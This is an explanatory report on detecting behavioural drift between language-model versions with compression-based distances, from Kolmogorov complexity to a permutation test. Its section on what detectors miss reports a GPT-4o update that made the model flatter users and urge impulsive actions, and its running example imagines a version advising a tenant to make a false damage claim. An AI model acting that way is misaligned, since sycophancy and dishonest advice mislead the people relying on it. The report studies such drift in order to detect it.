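# Compression-based distances for detecting behavioral drift between versions of a language model

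## What does it mean for a model to drift from one version to the next?

Behavioral drift is a change between versions of a language model in how it responds to the same prompts. A language model is a program that takes a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and continues it with a response, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies revise their models, often several times a year, and people who rely on a model need to know whether its current version still behaves like the one they tested.

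One way to check for drift is to use an ordinary file compressor, such as a zip program. Two texts that share a lot of structure compress better together than separately, so their compressed sizes can be used to estimate how similar they are. Comparing responses from before and after an update in this way gives a distance between the two versions of the model.

### What a version is and what changes it

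In the narrow sense, a version of a language model is one fixed set of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Most users of commercial models never handle the weights directly. They send a prompt and a model name to a provider's programming interface (API), and the response also depends on the instructions, filters and settings the provider has added. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares whole configurations, each a model together with its prompting and sampling settings. The configuration is a sensible unit for drift too, because users see a changed response whichever part of the system caused it.

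Providers change the weights mainly through further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. These later stages are called post-training. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the first year after launch, each with new post-training. Businesses also fine-tune models, for customer service, legal research or medical triage. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, warns that such a change in the weights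 can alter behavior anywhere, including on tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning.

Quantization alters the weights without any training, by storing them at lower precision so that the model takes less memory and costs less to run. In a 4-bit copy, each weight has one of sixteen values. A provider can also leave the weights alone and edit the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every user's text. Faults in the serving infrastructure can also change a model's responses. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the responses of its Claude models in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

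A model's name often doesn't show that the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The name can stay the same even when the provider discloses the change. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI switched the name chat-latest to a new model four times between late June and late November 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

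Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights behind a model ID fixed for as long as the ID exists. It adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. Outsiders have to take these commitments on trust. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none lets an external party confirm that the model it serves is the one evaluated in its safety reports. Someone who suspects a change has little evidence beyond the model's responses.

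### Why one version gives different responses

A model can give different responses to the same prompt, which makes comparing responses harder. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and each response is a sample from that distribution.

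A setting called the temperature controls how much the sampled tokens vary. If z is the model's score for a token and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). When the model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it should always pick the higher-scoring one.

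In practice, even temperature 0 leaves some variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one unchanged model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The variation arose because the servers process requests in batches. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

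Drift is a change in the distribution of a model's responses to the same prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict form of this idea, in which two models are equivalent only if their distributions match for every prompt. A difference between two single responses is therefore no proof of drift. Suppose a model, asked whether a certain family should rent or buy, recommends renting in 70% of its responses. Two runs of that unchanged model disagree 42% of the time. If an update lowers the share to 40%, a run of the old version and a run of the new one disagree 54% of the time. This large change raises the disagreement rate by only 12 percentage points, and someone who has measured only the 54% cannot interpret it. A claim of drift needs a within-version baseline, which is the amount of difference that sampling noise produces alone,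 in this case 42%.

### Four kinds of drift

A tenant might tell a model that the landlord is keeping a $1,200 deposit over $450 of damage, and ask what to do. The old version answers in two plain sentences that the landlord owes $750 and that the tenant should ask for it in writing.

Drift in surface form affects length, formatting or phrasing. For example, the new version might give the same advice as a bulleted list under a heading. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that between a stable and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the use of tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% and the use of typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

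Drift in meaning changes the content of the advice without necessarily making it better or worse. For example, the new version suggests calling a tenants' association where the old one suggested writing a letter. Drift in skill makes responses more or less correct, as when the new version gets the subtraction wrong and arrives at $850.

A value shift is drift in what the model favors, refuses, accepts or recommends. The new version might advise the tenant to claim that the damage was there from the start. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured a less dramatic case by having models decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. When Facchini called one model under the same identifier a year later, it still favored founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. How easily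 values move seems to depend on training. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values, and later training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses shifts them only when the two responses express strongly different values, which they rarely do in widely used datasets.

One change can cause several kinds of drift at once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a system-prompt instruction for the company's coding tool to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. The instruction concerned surface form, but it also lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3%, with the weights unchanged. Anthropic's pre-release evaluations did not show the drop.

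### What a detector can miss, and what it can exaggerate

A detector may detect one kind of drift and miss another. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt that the behavior was slightly off. But no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The testers had noticed drift in surface form, but OpenAI released the update with a shift in values as well, and began to withdraw it three days later.

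Summary scores can miss changes in behavior because opposite changes cancel. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is right on 75% of questions both before and after quantization, while 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Two versions that each score 60% could both be right on as few as 20% of the questions. The same happens with bias scores. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that between 13% and 21% of responses flipped on some tests even where quantization had not significantly changed the overall bias score. Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary run over seven dimensions of misaligned behavior, the overall score did not move although two dimensions had clearly shifted.

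Not every detected change is a problem. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared small chat models with quantized copies of themselves. The 8-bit copies worded most of their replies differently from the originals, yet the rate of harmful replies did not measurably change. Some 4-bit copies refused more often than the originals, and some less often. A detector that reacts to wording would have raised an alarm in both cases. An update may also be an improvement. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for instance from an answer to a refusal. It treats a value above zero as a reason to inspect those requests, not as a failure in itself. This statistic does not register a change when both versions answer a request but contradict each other.

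### How a compressor shortens a text

Lossless compression rewrites a file in fewer bits, from which a second program can restore the original exactly. It works because most files are partly predictable. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, divide compression into modeling, which finds the regularities, and coding, which writes them down compactly. Compressors differ mostly in their modeling.

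Dictionary compressors such as gzip, LZMA and zstandard detect strings that have already occurred. When a file of responses contains "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" for the second time, the compressor replaces the sentence with a short pointer that means, for example, "go back 2,000 characters and copy 37". Pointers can only reach back a limited distance, usually 32 kilobytes in gzip, and a repeat from further away takes up as much space as new text.

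Statistical compressors such as PPMd predict each byte (in English text, roughly each character) from the bytes before it. A byte to which the compressor gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. That is one bit when p is 1/2 and eight bits when p is 1/256, the same as an uncompressed byte. After "I'm sorr" the letter y is almost certain, so it takes almost no space. PPMd bases its predictions on what followed the same few bytes earlier in the file, so repeated text compresses better, even when the exact matches are short.

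Neither method accounts for meaning. gzip reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best program on the same benchmark, which uses neural networks, reduces it to about 97. Ordinary prose evidently contains much structure that gzip cannot find. Two sentences that express the same thought in different words may share few strings, in which case compressing them together saves little space.

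Compressing two texts together shows how similar they are. A second text that repeats the phrases and formats of the first adds few bytes to the compressed file, while one that shares nothing with it adds nearly its full compressed size. The normalized compression distance (NCD) turns these sizes into a single number, near 0 for near-identical texts and near 1 for unrelated ones.

Compression-based distances are attractive for detecting drift because they need only a model's responses, which every provider has to supply. Tieman and Markou compute their distances from the raw bytes of the responses, without labeled data, a trained classifier, a learned representation of the text, or access to the weights. Other methods depend on log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, and a provider can withhold those. OpenAI withholds them for GPT-6 Astra, which also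 does not accept a custom temperature.

Can a simple compression-based distance detect meaningful changes in a model's behavior or values after fine-tuning or an update? To do so usefully, it has to be sensitive, practical and valid. Sensitivity is how small a change it can detect from a given number of responses without flagging an unchanged model. Practicality depends on the price of the responses, the computing time and the human work required. Validity is whether a larger distance corresponds to a change that matters to the model's users. A distance that rises sharply when a model starts writing tables, but barely changes when it starts advising tenants to lie, could be sensitive and practical without being valid.

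## How does a compressor measure how alike two texts are?

Compression-based methods treat two texts as alike when a short description is enough to turn either one into the other. The normalized compression distance (NCD) estimates the length of that description. Its inventors derived it from an ideal measure that no computer can calculate. Their strongest claims are about the ideal measure, and NCD computed with a real program such as gzip keeps only some of that measure's properties.

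### The shortest program that prints a text

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. A million repetitions of "ab" have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, which the theory ignores.

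No lossless compressor can shrink x to fewer than K(x) bits, apart from that constant, and the output of real compressors can be far longer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2004), in *The Similarity Metric*, give the example of the first 10²³ binary digits of π. A program of perhaps 10,000 bits can compute them, but no standard compressor would shorten the file significantly, because it could not detect the rule that generates the digits.

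No program can calculate K(x) for every text x. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all possible texts for one with a complexity of at least a billion bits, and print it. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than a billion bits can print such a text. Finding a shorter program that prints x lowers the upper estimate of K(x), but in general nobody can tell when the estimate has reached K(x).

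### The information distance

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. It is tiny if x is a copy of y, and close to K(x) if y doesn't help produce x. It is a poor distance measure because K(x|y) can differ from K(y|x). *Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with the *Mona Lisa*. A program that turns a blank canvas into the painting has to contain the whole painting, but a program that does the reverse can be very short.

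Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, a paper first published in 1998, solved this by looking for the shortest single program that converts each text into the other. Up to a small logarithmic term, its length is the larger of the two conditional complexities:

E(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}

The larger one is enough because the two conversions can share information. Suppose x and y are unrelated strings of n random bits. Converting either into the other takes n bits. A single string of n bits that marks the positions where x and y differ works for both conversions, since flipping the marked bits in either x or y gives the other.

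This information distance is "universal", meaning that for every admissible distance D, E(x,y) is at most D(x,y) plus a constant that does not depend on the texts. A distance is admissible if it meets two main conditions: a program can approximate it from above, and no more than about 2^d texts lie within distance d of any given text. The second, called the density condition, excludes useless measures such as one that puts every pair of different texts at distance 1/2.

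To prove this, suppose y is at distance d from x under D. A program that has x can list all texts within distance d of it. The list has at most about 2^d entries, so about d bits are enough to pick out y. K(y|x) is therefore at most about d, and the same argument bounds K(x|y). So whenever an admissible distance between two texts is small, each has a short description in terms of the other, and E is already based on the shortest such descriptions.

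### Correcting for size

E is an absolute number of bits, which is misleading when texts differ in size. Vitányi and colleagues explain the problem with bacterial genomes. *E. coli* has about 4.8 million bases and its close relative *H. influenzae* about 1.8 million. Most of the information distance between them comes from the difference in length, so E puts *H. influenzae* closer to *A. fulgidus*, a more remote species with 2.18 million bases. Li and colleagues therefore divide by the larger complexity, which gives the normalized information distance (NID):

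NID(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

The NID uses the larger of the two texts' complexities as its denominator. It therefore runs from 0 to 1 and satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third text can't be shorter than the direct route. It also remains universal. Li and colleagues proved that it exceeds any admissible normalized distance by at most a term that shrinks as the texts become more complex. Dividing by the length of the texts would break the triangle inequality, and dividing by the complexity of the pair would give two completely unrelated texts a distance of 1/2 instead of 1.

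The NID is even harder to calculate than K is. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009), in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*, proved that no program can approach it steadily from above, as one can with K, or from below. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020), in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*, showed that no such one-sided approximation can stay within a fixed error smaller than 1/2 for all pairs of texts. A program that always answers 1/2 is already never off by more than 1/2.

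### From the ideal to a working formula

To get a usable formula, one first removes the conditional complexities. Printing x and y together takes about as many bits as printing y and then printing x with the help of y. So K(x|y) is roughly K(xy) − K(y), where xy is the two texts joined end to end, and K(y|x) is roughly K(xy) − K(x). The larger of these is K(xy) minus the smaller of K(x) and K(y). One then replaces each K with C, the size that a real compressor achieves:

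NCD(x,y) = [C(xy) − m] / M

where m is the smaller of the two separate compressed sizes, C(x) and C(y), and M is the larger.

If y is the text with the larger compressed size, the NCD is [C(xy) − C(x)] / C(y). The numerator is the number of extra bytes y takes up once the compressor has read x, and the denominator is the number y takes up alone. An NCD of 0.8 means that y takes up 20% fewer bytes when the compressor reads x first.

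Hurwitz and colleagues give a toy example with three short strings: x is "ababa", y is "babab" and z is "abcefg". Their illustrative compressor reduces x and y to 4 bytes each and z to 5. It compresses x and y together to 5 bytes, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. It compresses x and z together to 8 bytes, so their distance is (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80. If compressing x and z together had saved no space, they would have taken 9 bytes and their distance would have been 1.

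Real compressors add overhead. For example, gzip writes at least 18 bytes of header and checksum into every file. With 18 bytes added to each size in the toy example, the distances fall to 0.05 and 0.17. The effect is weaker for texts as long as a typical response, but two unrelated responses that each compress to 400 bytes, not counting the overhead, would still have a distance of 0.96 instead of 1.

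Differences in length also affect the NCD, even though it corrects for size. Suppose a new response repeats an old one word for word and then adds an equal amount of new material. The old response doesn't help compress the addition, so the distance is about 0.5. If the new response is four times the size of the old one it contains, the distance is about 0.75. An update that only makes a model wordier can therefore produce large distances.

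### What a compressor has to guarantee

A real compressor is not the ideal one, so theorems about the NID do not automatically apply to the NCD. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression* (2005), set out four conditions under which the main properties survive. They call a compressor "normal" if it meets all four, up to an error that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length:

- Idempotence: C(xx) = C(x). A second copy of a text costs nothing.
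- Monotonicity: C(xy) ≥ C(x). Adding text never makes the compressed file smaller.
- Symmetry: C(xy) = C(yx). The order of the texts does not matter.
- Distributivity: C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz). Joining x and y directly is no more expensive than linking both to a third text z.

With a normal compressor, the NCD is a metric with values between 0 and 1, apart from small errors. Idempotence makes the distance from any text to itself 0, monotonicity rules out negative distances, and distributivity gives the triangle inequality.

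Monotonicity is rarely a problem in practice, and Cilibrasi and Vitanyi report that real compressors appear to satisfy distributivity. gzip and PPMZ, a relative of PPMd, are only roughly symmetric. Both adapt to the first text and must readjust when the second begins, so C(xy) and C(yx) can differ slightly. A user can compress the pair in both orders and keep the smaller size. bzip2, which rearranges a whole block of text before coding it, showed no departure from symmetry in Cilibrasi and Vitanyi's experiments. Distances there sometimes exceeded 1 with gzip and bzip2, but never with PPMZ.

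Real compressors violate idempotence more badly than the other guarantees. The survey *Information Distance: New Developments* (Vitányi, 2012) reports that distances between mitochondrial genomes and exact copies of themselves were between 0.002 and 0.006 with PPMZ, but between 0.5 and 1 with gzip. This makes a genome look about as far from itself as from an unrelated one. According to the survey, gzip works fine on texts such as books. Anyone who plans to compare responses can easily check for this problem by computing the distance between each response and its own copy. If the result is far above 0, the compressor is failing to detect repeats, often because they are too far back in the file.

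### Other distances from the same sizes

Researchers have proposed several other distances based on C(x), C(y) and C(xy). Hurwitz and colleagues point out that the main ones share a common form:

distance = 1 − [C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)] / f(x,y)

The expression in square brackets is the number of bytes saved by compressing the texts together. Only the normalizing term f differs. The compression-based dissimilarity measure (CDM) simplifies to C(xy) / [C(x) + C(y)] and runs from about 0.5 to 1. Compression-based cosine divides by a geometric mean, like the cosine similarity between two vectors. In the toy example, compressing the similar pair together saves 3 bytes and compressing the dissimilar pair together saves 1, which leads to these distances:

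| Measure | Normalizing term f(x,y) | "ababa" and "babab" | "ababa" and "abcefg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCD | max{C(x), C(y)} | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| CDM | C(x) + C(y) | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Compression-based cosine | √(C(x)·C(y)) | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Chen-Li metric | C(xy) | 0.40 | 0.88 |

All four distances rank the pairs in the same order, and Hurwitz and colleagues note that results in practice are usually very similar too. If one distance fails to detect a kind of drift because joint compression saves the same number of bytes before and after the drift, switching to another will rarely help.

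The Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance (LZJD) runs only the part of a dictionary compressor that splits a text into a set of substrings it has not seen before. To get the distance between two texts, LZJD divides the number of substrings in both sets by the number in at least one, and subtracts the result from 1. "ababa" splits into a, b and ab, with a leftover a that is already in the set, while "babab" splits into b, a and ba. The sets share two of four distinct substrings, so the distance is 0.5. For "ababa" and "abcefg" it is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. The program reads each text only once, so comparing 1,000 responses with one another takes 1,000 passes instead of nearly half a million joint compressions.

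### Conditional code length

A compressor can also compare one text with a collection. If B is a pool of texts joined together and x is a new text, the conditional code length is C(Bx) − C(B), the number of extra bytes needed to compress x after B. A classifier can compute this length using a pool from each class and assign x to the class with the shortest length. Unlike the NCD, conditional code length is asymmetric, because B serves as a model and x as a sample to test against it.

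This links compression to standard quantities in information theory. If a compressor expects events with probabilities q, at about −log₂ q bits each, and they really occur with probabilities p, the average cost is the cross-entropy:

H(p,q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, the shortest average length that any code can achieve for data from p. KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average extra length from using a code optimized for q on that data. It is 0 when p and q match and positive otherwise. Conditional code length estimates the cross-entropy between the source of x and the model the compressor has built from B. It can be large because x is unlike B, but also because x is long or hard to predict. Isolating the divergence requires subtracting an estimate of the entropy, such as the code length of x when it is compressed after a pool from its own source.

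The penalty can be small even when behavior changes a lot. In the earlier example, the share of responses that recommend renting fell from 70% to 40%. If each response consists only of the word "rent" or "buy", a code that fits the old shares uses 0.51 bits for each "rent" and 1.74 for each "buy", so the new responses take 1.25 bits on average. A code that fits the new shares needs 0.97, so the divergence is 0.28 bits per response. Real responses also contain a few hundred words around the recommendation, which compress to thousands of bits.

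Compressors match this theory only approximately. gzip does not calculate probabilities for whole texts, and any compressor given a small pool of text can model its source only roughly. Most compressors also keep adapting to x as they process it. Normalized relative compression, one of the two measures used in *Context Steering* (Sarasa Durán, Granados Fontecha and Rodriguez Ortíz, 2025), avoids this last problem. It requires a special compressor that encodes x using only material from a reference text y, and it divides the compressed size by the uncompressed size of x. The ratio shows how much of x the reference alone can account for.

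Which of several candidates is closest to a text x sometimes depends on whether closeness is measured by conditional code length or the NCD. Hurwitz and colleagues proved that both measures give the same closest candidate if all candidates have the same compressed size, because then only the compressed size of the candidate joined with x varies, and both measures increase with it. With unequal sizes, the results can differ. Suppose x compresses to 100 bytes. Candidate A also compresses to 100 bytes, and to 150 together with x. Candidate B compresses to 400 bytes, and to 440 together with x. B is closer by conditional code length, because x adds only 40 bytes to B but 50 to A. A is closer by the NCD, at 0.50 against 0.85 for B, because most of B has nothing to do with x. Someone who compares pools of responses should therefore give them equal compressed sizes, or decide beforehand which measure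 fits their question.

### Does universality cover what an evaluator cares about?

*Universal Similarity* describes the NCD as a method that analyzes all features of two files at once and judges their similarity by the most dominant feature they share. The theorems do not show that this holds for the values expressed in a response, so they do not justify compressing the responses of two versions instead of writing questions about honesty or fairness.

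The NID is no larger than any admissible distance, so two texts that are close by any one of those distances are also close in the NID. But an evaluator looking for drift needs the opposite guarantee, that texts are far apart if they differ in an important respect. Suppose two responses to the tenant with the $1,200 deposit contain the same letter to the landlord, except that one adds the false claim that the damage was there from the start. The shared wording makes the distance small, as the theory requires, however much the false claim matters to the evaluator.

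The density condition in Li and colleagues' theorem causes a less obvious problem, because it allows only the text itself to be at distance 0 from any text. An evaluator might want a distance that is 0 when two responses make the same recommendation and 1 when they do not. But countless different responses recommend renting, so this distance is not admissible and the theorem does not apply to it. To become admissible, it would have to include the bits needed to specify everything else in the response, and the recommendation would be one bit among thousands.

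Universality is also weaker for texts of limited length. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi acknowledge that it then covers only simple distances, meaning those a program can compute if its length is, say, logarithmic in the length of the text. A response of 2,000 characters has 16,000 bits, and the base-2 logarithm of 16,000 is about 14, so the program would be about 14 bits long. Even with a generous allowance for constant factors, no program of that size could recognize dishonest advice.

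The guarantee is very weak for a real compressor. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi proved that the NCD exceeds a computable similarity metric by at most about a/k, where k is the larger of C(x) and C(y), and a is the number of bits by which C(xy) exceeds the ideal K(xy). Nobody can calculate a, but in the Wikipedia benchmark gzip's file is 226 megabytes larger than the best program's, so a is at least that large for gzip. If x and y are the two halves of that text, k is about 162 megabytes, half the size of gzip's file, and a/k is at least 1.4. The theorem then allows the NCD to exceed the computable metric by 1.4 or more, which is no constraint because the NCD rarely exceeds 1.1.

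A stronger compressor produces smaller files, but not necessarily better distances. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi note that the three compressed sizes in the formula may shrink by different amounts, which can move the NCD away from its ideal value, though they did not observe this to any noticeable extent. Hurwitz and colleagues cite experiments with language models as compressors, in which better compression was not associated with more accurate classification.

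Even the ideal distance would count random detail as information. Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* for two copies of one simple image with independent noise in each. If the shared image takes S bits to describe and the noise in each copy takes N bits, each copy takes S + N bits and the two together take S + 2N, so their distance is N/(S + N). As the image gets larger, N outgrows S and the distance approaches 1. Achille and colleagues measured a distance of 97.1% between two pictures of the same ink print on paper with different textures.

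Random variation in wording has a similar effect when comparing a language model's responses. Suppose that two responses from one version share 100 bytes of compressed content and have 300 bytes each of their own, so the distance between them is 300/400 = 0.750. If the second response reverses its advice by adding "not", which takes 3 more bytes, the distance becomes 303/403, or 0.752. The reversal does change the distance, but by very little compared with the ordinary differences between responses.

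Tests on real data are more encouraging than the theory. Cilibrasi and Vitányi grouped 24 species in line with accepted biology, and their clusters of 36 pieces of pop, jazz and classical music contained only six errors. They concluded that unexpected features seldom dominate. However, the groups in these tests differ in many details at once, as jazz and classical pieces do. Results were worse where the feature of interest competed with another. When they clustered works by Russian authors in English translation, the groups partly followed the translators. In a comparison of 16 languages meant to show descent, gzip placed English with the Romance languages. Vitányi and colleagues call this historically wrong and attribute it to the large share of English vocabulary that comes from French and Latin.

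The dominant feature can also change from pair to pair. One pair of responses may be close because both are bulleted lists, another because both quote the prompt, and a third because both refuse. Sarasa Durán and colleagues warn that a measure that detects many kinds of redundancy can end up rating every pair as similar, each for a different reason. To avoid this, they use labeled examples to select the reference texts whose distances best separate the classes. This works in their experiments, but it gives up one of the main advantages of compression, which is that it needs no labeled data.

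The choice of compressor also influences which features count. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) describes the NCD as free of parameters and features, but adds in parentheses that the compressor can be viewed as a parameter or a feature. Achille and colleagues prove that no fully general definition can separate meaningful structure from noise, so someone has to decide what counts as structure. Choosing gzip favors exact repeats of strings.

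Vitányi and colleagues recommend such methods for exploring data whose important features are unknown. They point out that an algorithm without features or parameters "cannot mind read", and that people who already know which feature they want should measure it directly. By that advice, an evaluator who worries that a model has begun to recommend lying should test for that directly. Checking whether anything at all about the responses has changed is closer to the use for which the inventors designed the distance.

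## How can the distance be turned into a test for drift?

A test for drift needs repeated responses from both versions to measure the sampling noise. It also needs a way to calculate how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

### How much an unchanged version varies

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured how much the outputs of two unchanged models varied across repeated runs. The models were GPT-4o mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, and Llama 3.1 8B, run locally. The prompts covered five categories, from loose requests for a summary or advice to instructions with strict constraints on the output. Nicholson ran 100 prompts 30 times each and another 25 prompts 20 times each, at temperatures 0 and 0.7.

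The study used two main measures. The distinct share is the number of different responses divided by the number of runs. Word overlap (Jaccard similarity) is the number of words that two responses have in common, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Exact repeats of the same prompt gave these averages:

| Model | Temperature | Distinct share | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
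| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0.240 | 0.893 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.093 | 0.966 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 0.987 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.987 | 0.471 |

A distinct share of 0.24 means about seven different responses in 30 runs. At temperature 0.7, almost every response was new, and two responses from the same unchanged model shared only about half their words.

Small changes to a prompt's wording also affect the output. When Nicholson substituted synonyms or made other minor edits, the distinct share at temperature 0 rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama. A drift test should therefore send both versions identical prompts.

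The study covers only two fairly small models and counts words, so its numbers are not a baseline for the NCD. Tieman and Markou measured the NCD between repeated responses from the same model at temperature 1. The average ranged from 0.483 for the most uniform of their 38 configurations to 0.719 for the most varied. No single threshold can work for all models, because an NCD of 0.65 between versions would be well above the baseline for some of these models and below it for others.

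### The procedure

The test compares an old version P with a new version Q:

1. Fix a set of prompts, along with the system prompt, the temperature, the length limit and every other setting.
2. Send each prompt n times to P and n times to Q, each time in a fresh conversation. If both versions are still available, alternate between them, so that any trouble with the servers affects both.
3. For each prompt, compute the NCD of every pair among the 2n responses. With 20 responses per version, that makes 780 pairs per prompt.
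4. For each prompt, take three averages: d(P,Q) over pairs with one old and one new response, d(P,P) over pairs of old responses, and d(Q,Q) over pairs of new ones.
5. Combine them into the statistic E = 2d(P,Q) − d(P,P) − d(Q,Q), and average E over all prompts.
6. Within each prompt, reassign the labels "old" and "new" at random, n of each, and recompute the average E. Repeat this N times, for instance 999.
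7. Count how many of the N reshuffled values are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + count)/(N + 1). A small p-value, say below 0.05, is evidence of drift.

Every pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, because responses about different topics are far apart whichever version produced them. Step 6 reuses the distances already computed and requires no further compression, because reshuffling changes only which average each distance belongs to.

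The test should sample responses at the temperature at which people use the model. At temperature 0, an unchanged version gives nearly the same response each time, so both baselines are close to 0 and the test can detect even a trivial change in the wording of the most likely response. But it will mostly miss changes in how often the model would give less likely responses.

### Why one baseline is not enough

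E is twice the amount by which the cross-version mean d(P,Q) exceeds the average of the two within-version baselines. It uses both baselines because the simpler comparison, d(P,Q) against the old version's baseline alone, can be badly misleading when one version is more varied than the other.

Suppose that two responses are at distance 0 if they make the same recommendation and 1 if they don't. An update raises the share of responses that recommend renting from 60% to 90%. Two old responses then disagree 48% of the time, two new ones 18%, and an old and a new one 42%. The cross-version mean of 0.42 is lower than the old baseline of 0.48, so comparing the two would miss the change. If the update had instead lowered the share from 90% to 60%, the cross-version mean would still be 0.42, but the old baseline would be only 0.18, and the change would look large. E is 2 × 0.42 − 0.48 − 0.18 = 0.18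 in both cases.

The same thing happens with wording. An update that makes a model's phrasing more varied can raise the cross-version mean even if the typical response stays the same, and one that makes it more uniform can lower it. Subtracting both baselines corrects for much of this effect but not all of it, since a version with more varied responses has a different distribution. *DTH* describes the same difficulty in microbiome research, where a popular test on tables of pairwise distances reacts to both a shift between groups and a change in their spread. Reports of E should therefore include the three averages. If d(Q,Q) is much larger than d(P,P), the new version's responses have become more varied, and that may be the only change.

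### A small example

In an invented example, the old version answers a prompt with responses a₁ and a₂, which are 0.60 apart, and the new version answers it with b₁ and b₂, which are 0.70 apart. The distances between old and new responses are 0.72 (a₁ and b₁), 0.76 (a₁ and b₂), 0.74 (a₂ and b₁) and 0.78 (a₂ and b₂), with a mean of 0.75. E is therefore 2 × 0.75 − 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.20.

There are only three ways to divide four responses into two pairs:

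| Grouping | Distances within the pairs | Mean distance between the pairs | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂ (the true one) | 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| a₁, b₁ and a₂, b₂ | 0.72 and 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| a₁, b₂ and a₂, b₁ | 0.76 and 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The true grouping has the highest E, but a random grouping would match it a third of the time, so this prompt alone is not enough to show drift. If five prompts all gave these same distances, the average E would reach 0.20 only if reshuffling restored the true grouping in all five, which has a probability of 1 in 243, or about 0.004. Many prompts with a few responses each can therefore provide strong evidence even when no single prompt does.

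The negative values are valid. Leaving out the distance between each item and itself makes the estimate unbiased but allows it to fall below zero, as Stone (2026) explains in *PTED*, a program for comparing two samples with the same kind of statistic. If the two versions are identical, E averages zero, so it must sometimes be negative.

### What the permutation test guarantees

If P and Q have the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary, and the true labeling is no more likely than any other to produce an unusually large E. A test at the 5% level then raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. As Stone points out, this holds for any distribution and any number of samples. It also holds when the labels are shuffled only within subgroups of the data, which is why reshuffling within prompts is valid. A poor distance does not cause extra false alarms either, so the guarantee holds even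 if the NCD violates the triangle inequality or ignores meaning entirely.

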